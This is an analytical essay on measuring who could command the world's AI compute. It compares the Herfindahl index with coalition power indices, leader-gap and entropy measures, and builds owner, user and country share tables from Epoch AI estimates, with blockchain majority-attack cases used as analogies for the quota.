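# Measuring who could command AI compute: coalition power indices, leader gaps and entropy compared with the Herfindahl index

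## What the Herfindahl index can and cannot say about decisive advantage

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train, study and run AI models. People who study the balance of power in AI watch it closely because it is one of the main things that drive AI progress and because outsiders can estimate its quantity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e.

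A holder's share is its H100e divided by the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts that total at around 20 million H100e and estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, so the share each uses differs from the share it owns.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) condenses a list of shares into one figure. Two economists arrived at it independently. According to ProMarket (2024), Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study patterns of trade, and Orris Herfindahl used the index itself in a 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry. The calculation squares each share and adds up the squares:

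HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of the largest holder, s₂ that of the second largest, and so on for all n holders. The index has a maximum of 1 if shares are written as fractions and 10,000 if they are written as percentages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The arithmetic would be the same for four holders of compute. Dividing 1 by the fractional index gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. For the four firms it is 1/0.26, or about 3.85. Political scientists call this quantity the effective number of parties, after a 1979 article by Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera, and much of the criticism of it comes from political science.

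US competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers. They regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is likely to enhance market power. The legal test, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, is whether a merger may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Studies of the AI industry also use the HHI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports it for a network of AI organisations, along with the Gini coefficient (a general measure of inequality) and the share of the top 10%. The compute and hardware slice has 740 organisations and an HHI of 0.054, the highest of any slice. Those shares are based on counts of business relationships, and weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

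The Herfindahl index was built to measure competition among sellers. Whether one firm or state could use AI to overpower the rest is a different question, and the index may not be suited to it.

### Three worries under one name

The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used it to mean a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and linked it to the idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. For measurement, a decisive advantage can be defined more simply as a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others combined. At least three different worries fit that definition.

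The most literal reading of decisive advantage is that a single party holds more than all the others combined, which makes half of the total the natural threshold. Whether half is the right threshold is disputed. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, a commenter called diegocaleiro objected to an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become some 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. diegocaleiro argued that a project would not need more than half of the world's economic output. Control of a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a project could also steal what it did not produce. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than to let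 it plunder theirs. Christiano also suggested that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if the importance of different resources changed abruptly, which would be a problem for any measure based on shares.

Another worry is that a few parties could cross the line together. Some writers hope for this. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to pull ahead together in AI infrastructure. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe proposals in which a coalition of US-aligned democracies stays ahead and then presses other states to accept a non-proliferation regime. A treaty could have a similar effect. In pimpale's example, an enforceable agreement to build advanced AI in one joint project, with strong punishments for countries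 that defect, would give a decisive advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

The remaining worry is the gap between the leader and the runner-up, whatever the leader's share of the total. Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress depends on the quality of the best available systems, so any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. A small lead at the right moment would then be enough for a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's AI but none over rivals who are only slightly behind. If progress is continuous in that way, the leader needs a very substantial lead, and having several contenders close together at the top is reassuring. Both sides think the gap matters,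 but they disagree about how large it has to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise stresses that a military advantage is necessarily relative to what other states have.

All of this is about power or capability, and compute is only an input to those. The narrower question is what we can learn about each worry from the HHI of compute shares.

### What the index reveals about the largest share

Someone who knows only the HHI can still work out limits on s₁, the largest share. The ceiling comes first. The square of the largest share is one of the terms in the sum, and none of the other terms is negative, so s₁² ≤ HHI. Taking square roots gives s₁ ≤ √HHI. For the floor, note that no share exceeds s₁. Each squared share sᵢ × sᵢ is therefore at most s₁ × sᵢ. Adding up over all holders gives HHI ≤ s₁ × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ), and since the shares sum to 1, HHI ≤ s₁. Together:

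HHI ≤ s₁ ≤ √HHI

In *Conservation of balance in the size of parties*, Taagepera (2005) states the same relation in terms of effective numbers. The leader's share cannot exceed the square root of the Herfindahl index, which is Hirschman's original version of the index.

If the HHI is below 2,500, the largest share is below √0.25, or one half, so nobody has a majority. If the HHI is above 5,000, the largest share is above one half, so somebody has a majority. Between 2,500 and 5,000, there may or may not be a majority holder.

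Similar reasoning applies to two holders acting together. An HHI below 1,250 rules out any pair with a majority, and an HHI above 2,500 guarantees that the two largest holders have one. If two holders have more than half between them, the sum of their squared shares is smallest when they are equal, at just over a quarter each, so the HHI must exceed 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, or 1,250 points. If the two largest holders have half or less between them, the HHI cannot exceed 0.25, or 2,500 points. When the leader's share s₁ is less than a quarter, this follows because the HHI never exceeds s₁. When s₁ is between a quarter and a half, nobody else has more than ½ − s₁, so the HHI is at most s₁² + (½ − s₁)(1 − s₁), which never exceeds 0.25 in that range.

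| HHI | One holder with more than half | Two holders with more than half between them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,250 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1,250 to 2,500 | Impossible | Possible |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Possible | Certain |
| Above 5,000 | Certain | Certain |

These bounds have some practical use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, uses Epoch AI data to compute an HHI for individual firms and for the developers' countries. The index stays near 500 for firms but rises past 5,000 for countries. The bounds imply that no firm in those data can have a share above about 22% and no two firms can have a majority, yet one country must have more than half. The answer therefore depends on who counts as a single holder, and no formula applied afterwards can undo that choice.

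The limits are tighter if the number of holders is known. *The effective number of parties given the share of the largest component* (Hanretty, 2025) sets out the exact bounds, which Taagepera derived in 2007. For a given largest share, the HHI is lowest when all the other holders have equal shares. If the leader holds exactly half, that minimum is n/(4(n − 1)), where n is the number of holders. If the HHI is below this value, no holder has a majority. On the 10,000-point scale, the cut-off is 3,750 for three holders and 3,125 for five, and it falls towards 2,500 as the number of holders grows.

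Even so, real cases fall in the uncertain zone. The supply-chain study gives an HHI of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Three firms supply it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the HHI is above the cut-off for three holders. The exact bounds put the largest firm's market share between 45 and 57%, so we can't tell from the index alone whether one firm outsells the other two combined.

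### Equal indices and unequal power

The Herfindahl index (HHI) can be almost the same whether or not one holder has a majority of the world's AI compute, as two invented distributions show. In the first, one holder has 55%, three have 10% each and fifteen have 1% each, so the HHI is 3,025 + 300 + 15 = 3,340. In the second, three holders have 35%, 35% and 30%, so the HHI is 1,225 + 1,225 + 900 = 3,350. The effective number of holders is 2.99 in both cases.

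The holder with 55% needs nobody's agreement, and the other eighteen would fall short of a majority even if they all allied, with 45% between them. In the three-way split, a majority takes any two holders. The holder with 30% is as good an ally as either holder with 35%, since every pair has at least 65%. These situations are close to opposite in terms of decisive advantage, but their HHI scores are nearly identical, with the three-way split scoring as slightly more concentrated. Entropy, another measure of how evenly shares are spread, does separate the two, but it ranks the distribution with the 55% holder as more even.

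Even when the number of holders is known, the HHI does not always show whether one of them has a majority. It does in the three-holder distribution in the example, where an HHI of 3,350 rules out a majority because it is below the cut-off of 3,750. The example's other distribution has nineteen holders, but the ambiguity can also arise between distributions with the same number of holders. Taagepera compares two parliaments of 100 seats with five parties each, one divided 52–18–10–10–10 and the other 38–38–21–2–1. Both have an effective number of 3.00, but one party controls the first parliament outright, while a majority in the second requires two of the three largest parties.

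The HHI is an even worse guide to the gap between the leader and the runner-up, so it is of little use to anyone worried about a runaway leader. Two holders with 51% and 49% produce an HHI of 5,002, although the leader is barely ahead. A leader with 20% facing eighty holders with 1% each produces an HHI of 480, which the US authorities would not call even moderately concentrated, although the leader is twenty times the size of any other holder. More generally, the top two holders can be exactly tied at any HHI up to 5,000. At any HHI below the maximum, the leader can also be any number of times larger than the runner-up, provided that the rest is divided finely enough.

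The HHI also does not reflect an alliance until someone decides to count its members as one holder. If the two holders with 35% merged, the HHI of the three-way split would rise by 2 × 35 × 35 = 2,450 points to 5,800, and the bounds would correctly show a majority. Before the merger, the HHI of 3,350 guarantees that the two largest holders could reach a majority together. It does not show which other pairs could do the same, or how much each holder's cooperation is worth.

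### Repairs and alternatives

Political scientists noticed long ago that the effective number of parties can obscure a majority. Golosov (2009), in *The Effective Number of Parties*, objects that the number is unrealistically high when one party has more than 50%. Caulier and Dumont (2005), in *The effective number of relevant parties*, likewise argue that a party with a majority of seats can form a government by itself, so only one party matters for forming a government, yet the effective number is always higher than one. They quote Taagepera as conceding that the measure is less useful in such cases, and as asking how much it matters whether a dominant party has 53% or 57%. Taagepera offered them a partial defence, which was that the difference shows how much the majority party can lose at the next election and still keep its majority. For compute, the size of a majority similarly gives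 some indication of how long it might last while rivals build data centres, which is a separate question from who holds the majority now.

The simplest fix is to publish the largest share, s₁, next to the index. Taagepera suggests reporting it as 1/s₁, and Dunleavy and Boucek, in *Constructing the number of parties* (2003), average that figure with the effective number of parties. To check whether a single holder has a majority, s₁ is enough without the HHI.

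The repair is not enough for the other two worries. A division of 40, 30 and 30 and a division of 40, 40, 10 and 10 both have a largest share of 40% and an HHI of 3,400. In the three-way division, the leader is ten points ahead of the next holder and can form a majority with either of the others. In the four-way division, two holders are tied at 40%. Each can form a majority with the other or with both small holders, but not with just one small holder, because 40 and 10 make only half. Neither published figure shows these differences in the balance of power.

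Three families of measures may improve on the Herfindahl index. Coalition power indices, from voting theory, measure how often a holder's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Leader-gap measures, from industrial economics, compare the largest holder with the runner-up or with all the other holders. Entropy measures, from information theory, describe how evenly the shares are spread and give small holders more weight than the Herfindahl index, which squares each share.

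None of these measures is new in itself. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews how the two best-known power indices, the Shapley–Shubik and the Banzhaf index, are used to work out who controls a company through its shareholdings, a problem fairly similar to the compute one. AI researchers also use power indices to explain AI models, and *Dimensions of Power* (2026) is a guide to doing so. Applying the indices to the ownership or use of AI compute is new. There appears to be no published Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf calculation for compute shares, so any such figure has to be worked out from estimates of who has how many chips.

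## Building the table of compute shares

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 300,000 H100e of compute. SpaceX owns it, having acquired the AI developer xAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of the nearby Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site is also subject to US law. A table of compute shares could reasonably credit Colossus 1 to SpaceX, Anthropic or the United States.

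Before calculating any index, an analyst has to decide who counts as a holder and which stock of chips to divide among the holders. Nearly all the newest estimates come from Epoch AI. They cover owners and users at the end of 2025, while the data on where chips are located are older.

### Owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips towards the company that owns them, even if another company rents them. Epoch AI starts with total chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and divides them among owners. The chips that Google and Amazon design are easy to assign, since each company kept its own through 2025. Nvidia rarely names its buyers, but it discloses that the largest four or five account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the companies spend on equipment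 and buildings.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025, in millions (90% interval) | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 (derived) | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.3 (derived) | 12% |
| Meta | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 12% |
| Oracle | about 1.2 (derived) | 6% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | a little over 1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | 4% |
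| Smuggled to China | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) | 3% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| All others | about 2.6 | 13% |

Epoch AI estimates that the American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is about 14.2 million H100e. Google and Meta own 7.3 million of that, which leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is only an approximation based on the inputs to Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI puts their recent shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 21%, 9% and 7 to 8%. Applying those shares to the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 gives 2.7, 1.2 and 1.0 million. Amazon's own Trainium2 chips add 0.9 million, and AMD chips add roughly 0.3 million for Microsoft and 0.1 million for Oracle. The sum is 6.2 million, and the table scales the three companies'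 totals up proportionally to reach 6.9 million. Amazon and Meta are too close to rank on this evidence.

The "others" are mostly neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined, so the last row probably doesn't include a large owner. Without that row, the squares of the named shares add up to an HHI of about 1,240 if each Chinese company counts separately, or about 1,310 if they count as a single owner and the smuggled chips are included. Both figures are well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. *Artificial Intelligence*, the supply-chain study discussed earlier, reports a similar HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, although it uses shares of revenue instead of installed capacity.

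The shares are calculated from the total rated speed of chips sold since 2022. This total leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few by comparison. The total can also be revised. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. An error of that size moves Google's share by about one percentage point.

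Rated speed is also only a rough guide to usefulness. Epoch AI notes that chips differ in memory and software stability, so an H100e of one make can be more useful for a given task than an H100e of another. Conversion to H100e works best for training models. These differences matter most for China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new computing power measured by rated speed, because Huawei's chips may not perform as their ratings suggest.

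Epoch AI groups all companies based in mainland China in one row because it has not broken the figure down by customer, and it says that the category does not mean government ownership. Treating the row as one holder or as many therefore requires an assumption about whether Beijing could direct all of those companies.

### Users

OpenAI does not appear among the owners because it rents almost all the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable models. The estimates cover all the compute each developer used in December 2025 for research, training and running its models. Two of the five, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are part of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

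| Developer | H100e used, in millions | 90% interval | Share among the five | Share of 16 million operating worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10% | 4% |

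The last two columns give shares of different totals, and the choice of total greatly changes the HHI. Among the five developers alone, the HHI is about 2,220, above the 1,800 threshold. When their shares are calculated from all the compute operating in the world, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points. The narrower total suits someone worried about a race between these developers, but it leaves out every Chinese developer and the AI divisions of Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI (2026) says it covered the large US developers first because it knows that part of the industry better, and that leading Chinese labs would also fit its definition of a frontier developer.

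The evidence behind the five estimates is uneven. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud services gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to bias its estimate of a competitor. Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which would suggest a wider gap than the one in the memo. However, Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly towards the end of the year.

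Use is also hard to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total but includes similar arrangements in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the compute and books all of the revenue. According to Epoch AI, the choice could change either developer's figure by 10 to 25%. The medians for OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ by about 10%, so this choice alone could change which of them leads.

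### Why the owner and user tables disagree

Google owns about 5 million H100e, but Google DeepMind uses about 1.6 million. Epoch AI derives the second figure from the first in two steps.

First, Google has not yet switched on all the chips it has bought. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation. Because Google was buying quickly, this delay means that only about 69% of its chips, or 3.42 million H100e, were running at the end of 2025.

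The second step separates the lab's compute from its parent company's. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, where it competes for chips with advertising, search and other products. The average is 46%, or about 1.58 million of the 3.42 million total. The true fraction could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so DeepMind's interval is wide.

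Meta's total shrinks in much the same way. Of its 2.31 million H100e, about 1.72 million were running, and roughly half of those served the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. The rest of the running capacity, plus a small amount of rented capacity, gave Meta Superintelligence Labs about a million. Epoch AI calls its estimate of this split pretty rough, with an interval of 33 to 80% for the lab's share.

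The installation delay also affects the world total. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were operating, and if it takes two, about 12 million were. The five developers' combined 6.1 million would be 38% of the first figure and 51% of the second. Dividing a developer's operating chips by the 20 million sold, which is the figure most often quoted, would understate its share.

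Renting accounts for most of the remaining difference. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's compute, and Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's in 2025. Google therefore owns some of the chips that Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, uses to train its models. New contracts can change the user table without changing the owner table. If the Colossus 1 deal had been in force in December 2025, Anthropic would have had about 1.5 million H100e in the user table and SpaceXAI about 0.3 million.

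Ownership is starting to shift as well. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPU chips directly from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own between 10 and 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Both tables are also a year old, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers that together had 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total each year would have about 80% within five years.

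### Countries

Country shares are the least up to date of the three. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public records of about 500 AI supercomputers, which they defined as machines on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they started up. By March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Epoch AI gives almost the same figures for May 2025, and nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the same kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper on a coalition of democracies, mentioned earlier, still relied on the May 2025 figure when it was published in June 2026.

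These percentages are less reliable than their frequent citation suggests. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. Its coverage of TPUs is limited because Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, says little about where it puts them. Because the world's stock tripled in 2025, most of the chips in the owner table probably reached their buyers after the country data ended.

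A country's share can also be defined in several ways. The first row of the next table uses the location of the machines. The second uses the home country of the companies in the owner table, and the third uses the home country of the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, as counted in the supply-chain study. The HHI in each row is a minimum because it includes only these two countries.

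| What the shares are shares of | United States | China | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5,850 |
| Chips by the owner's home country, end of 2025 | at least 78% | 5 to 9% | 6,100 |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by the developer's home country | 41% | 48% | 4,000 |

The first two rows differ partly because companies build abroad. Most of China's chips are probably in China, but American companies have data centres in many countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the data centres needed for advanced AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so many of the 32 countries host machines that a foreign company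 controls.

Smuggling widens the range of estimates for China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e brought into China through 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. The rest of the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI considers values from 10 to 80%. The interval would put China's total share between about 7 and 13%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice that US export controls generally allowed as of April 2026.

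China leads in the third row because that row counts models, so a small model released by a university counts as much as one that cost a hundred million dollars to train. A chart of training compute by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows the United States and China with almost all of the estimated total for notable models. The supply-chain study's country index of 5,539 is also based on models released rather than compute, and it covers only 23 models from 2026 up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, so no country had a majority.

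Measured concentration is much higher when compute is grouped by country than by developer or owner. For the models of 2025, the Herfindahl index is about 490 by developer and a little over 4,000 by country. For chip ownership, it is about 1,300 by company and more than 6,100 by country. Grouping chip owners by country also raises the largest share from 25% to at least 78%, so one country holds a majority although no single company does.

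### Ownership, use and legal authority

Ownership deserves the most weight if the worry is that one company, or a few together, could shut everyone else out, because whoever runs the machines can switch them off or decline to renew a contract. The supply-chain study cites work by the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole on foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to deny competitors an input they need. Cloud companies that also develop AI have an obvious opportunity to do this.

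But ownership overstates what a company could use for its own purposes at short notice. Google would have to break contracts with its customers, or wait for them to expire, before it could give all its chips to DeepMind. Ownership can also be divided. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all of the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, and OpenAI is the main user but owns none of it. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally in such cases and warns against using its figures for financial analysis. If the table is meant to show who could cut off whom, Oracle seems the best choice of holder at Abilene, though Crusoe and Blue Owl would have some say.

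Counting compute by user fits the worry about a runaway leader better than counting it by owner. If AI progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run, which chips it can use this month matters more than who bought them. OpenAI leads narrowly by use but owns almost no compute, while Google owns about one and a half times as much as the next owner. Even the user table is only an approximation for this purpose, because developers also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which leaves around 900,000 H100e for research and training. Epoch AI's weaker evidence on Google DeepMind, from Google's accounts, suggests on the order of a million, so the order of the top two could easily be reversed for research alone.

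A renter can use rented compute only while the contract lasts and the owner is willing to honour it, so compute use is a poor measure of who would prevail in an open conflict.

Legal authority is the natural definition when the holders are states, alone or in alliance. Governments own little of this hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A state that wanted to command compute would mostly have to give orders to companies. It could try this with companies based on its territory, data centres located there, or the sellers of the chips. These can come under different governments. For example, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners. Most of its chips would probably be American designs subject to US export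 rules.

The last kind of authority is real but incomplete. Export controls cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's best chips, and those companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen, but some chips have been smuggled past the controls. Location is probably the most dependable basis for authority in an emergency, since a government can send police to a data centre within its borders but needs cooperation to reach one abroad. For everyday regulation, the owner's home country may matter more.

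Whether anyone has a majority also depends on which of the three definitions is used. No company owns more than about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and no developer uses more than about 15%, even allowing for a slow rollout of new chips. The United States has at least three-quarters of the world's AI compute, whether counted by location or by ownership. Whether that gives the US government command depends on what it could make US companies do and on how large a share command requires.

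## Deciding what share of compute amounts to command

A coalition power index is calculated from the holders' shares of compute and a quota, which is the share a coalition needs to count as commanding compute. A coalition that reaches the quota is called a winning coalition. Changing the quota can change every result even if the shares stay the same.

### Why half is the usual quota

The usual quota is more than half of the compute. A coalition that meets it has more than everyone else combined, which fits the definition of a decisive advantage as a lead over all others together.

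A quota just above half also ensures that any division of the holders into two camps has exactly one winner, unless they tie. With a quota of 40%, two separate coalitions of 45% each would both count as commanding the world's compute, which makes no sense if command means prevailing over everyone else. With a quota of two-thirds, a 60–40 split would leave nobody in command.

This reasoning assumes that everyone outside the coalition would unite against it. A party with 30% of the compute might overpower seventy holders of 1% each, one at a time, without reaching the quota. Measures of the leader's gap are better for assessing that danger.

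So far the case for setting the threshold at half is only arithmetic. A coalition with 51% of compute has slightly more than its opponents, but it can give them orders only if something turns that small difference into control.

### Where a majority commands by rule

On proof-of-work blockchains, a majority of computing power brings a kind of control. These blockchains, such as Bitcoin's, are shared ledgers kept without a central authority. Users broadcast digitally signed transactions. Computers called miners gather the transactions into blocks, each referring to the one before, and compete to add the next block by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle. A miner's chance of guessing first equals its share of the hashrate, the number of guesses the whole network makes per second. The winner publishes its block and collects a reward in new coins. If two versions of the ledger circulate,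 everyone's software follows the longer one. Blocks that appear only in the shorter version, called orphans, drop out of the ledger.

A miner with more than half of the hashrate can create blocks faster than the rest of the network combined, as the security firm Halborn explains. Such a miner could, for example, pay coins to an exchange and withdraw another currency in return, while secretly building its own chain that starts just before the payment and leaves it out. The secret chain grows faster on average, so it eventually becomes the longer one. When the miner publishes it, everyone's software switches to it and the payment disappears, but the miner keeps the money it withdrew. A majority miner can also collect all the rewards and shut out any transaction it chooses by refusing to build on anyone else's blocks.

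Half of the hashrate is a threshold because a miner with at least that share is certain to catch up eventually, however many blocks behind it is. A miner with a smaller share *a* that is *z* blocks behind has a probability of (a/(1 − a))ᶻ of ever catching up. From six blocks behind, the chance is 0.6% for a miner with 30% of the hashrate and 30% for a miner with 45%.

A miner with most of the hashrate still cannot spend other people's coins, because it cannot forge their signatures. It cannot award itself extra coins either, because other users' software rejects any block that breaks the rules, however long the chain. A miner with a slim majority also catches up slowly. With 51% of the hashrate, it gains only two blocks on its rivals for every hundred the network produces, so it needs about 300 blocks to make up a deficit of six. That would take about ten hours on Monero, a cryptocurrency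 that adds a block roughly every two minutes.

In August 2025, the blockchain project Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero. Halborn reported that the attack had allegedly succeeded, replacing six blocks in a row and orphaning around 60 in all. Lee and Kim (2025) tested the claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so they combined their own records of the network, data from Monero users who had monitored Qubic, and keys that Qubic released after each week of mining. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. Qubic's share exceeded 50% for a few short intervals, but its daily and weekly shares never reached 51%.

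Qubic still disrupted the network. It practised selfish mining, in which a miner holds back the blocks it finds so that its rivals waste effort on blocks that the network will discard. In the standard model, a miner that loses every tie needs more than a third of the hashrate to profit. Qubic averaged 28.3% in the ten periods when it seemed to be mining selfishly. Across those periods and the gaps after them, it earned 4% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. Monero's price fell 1% over the campaign. Even on a blockchain, then, the share a miner needs depends on its aim. A quarter was enough to cause trouble, selfish mining becomes profitable from about a third, and rewriting the ledger at will takes a lasting majority.

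Ronin, another blockchain, relies on a small group of approved validators instead of miners. In March 2022, attackers compromised five of them, a majority, through a single vulnerability and stole more than $625 million, according to *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025). Computing power played no part, but the rule was similar in that whoever controlled enough validators controlled the system.

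AI has no comparable rule. If a coalition acquires 51% of the world's AI compute, nobody's software automatically starts following that coalition, and the other 49% keeps working as before.

### Counting the smallest majority coalition

Blockchain researchers have a simple measure that also applies to AI compute, the smallest majority coalition. This is the fewest holders who together have more than half. Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, call it the Nakamoto coefficient and set the threshold at 51%. You calculate it by adding up holders' shares, starting with the largest, and counting how many holders it takes to pass the threshold.

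Srinivasan and Lee prefer this count to the Gini coefficient because it shows how many parties an attacker would have to compromise. They apply it to several parts of a blockchain, including its miners, exchanges and software developers, and take the lowest result as the figure for the whole system. In 2017, for example, two developers had made more than half of the changes to the main program for running Ethereum.

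The five frontier developers used a total of 6.13 million H100e in December 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 28% of that and Google DeepMind had 26%, so the smallest majority coalition has two members, with 54% between them. No other pair had a majority, since the next-largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, had 48%. The coalition's size is more certain than its membership. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval and the other estimates were right, Anthropic would rank second. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a majority with 53%, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would fall just short of one.

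The result depends even more on the denominator. A coalition has a majority only if the total is less than twice its own compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use 3.33 million H100e between them, which gives them a majority of any total below 6.65 million. The five developers' total is only about half a million below that limit, so adding developers that together use more than that would end the pair's majority. Chinese companies alone own more than a million H100e, though not all of it goes to frontier models.

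For all five developers together, the limit is 12.25 million H100e. Epoch AI's reference estimate of the compute operating worldwide is 16 million, well above that limit, so no coalition of the five commands the world's AI compute. All five together would have a narrow majority only under the assumption of slower installation, which puts the total at 12 million. Anyone who says that two companies hold a majority of AI compute should therefore add that the total covers only five developers.

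Among owners, the smallest majority coalition has three members. Google and Microsoft together own about 42% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and adding either Amazon or Meta would bring the total to about 53%. Among countries, the United States has a majority by itself, whether machines are counted by their location or by their owner's home country. Srinivasan and Lee found the same pattern in Bitcoin mining, which they described as surprisingly decentralised when they counted individual miners, even though China alone had more than 51% of the capacity.

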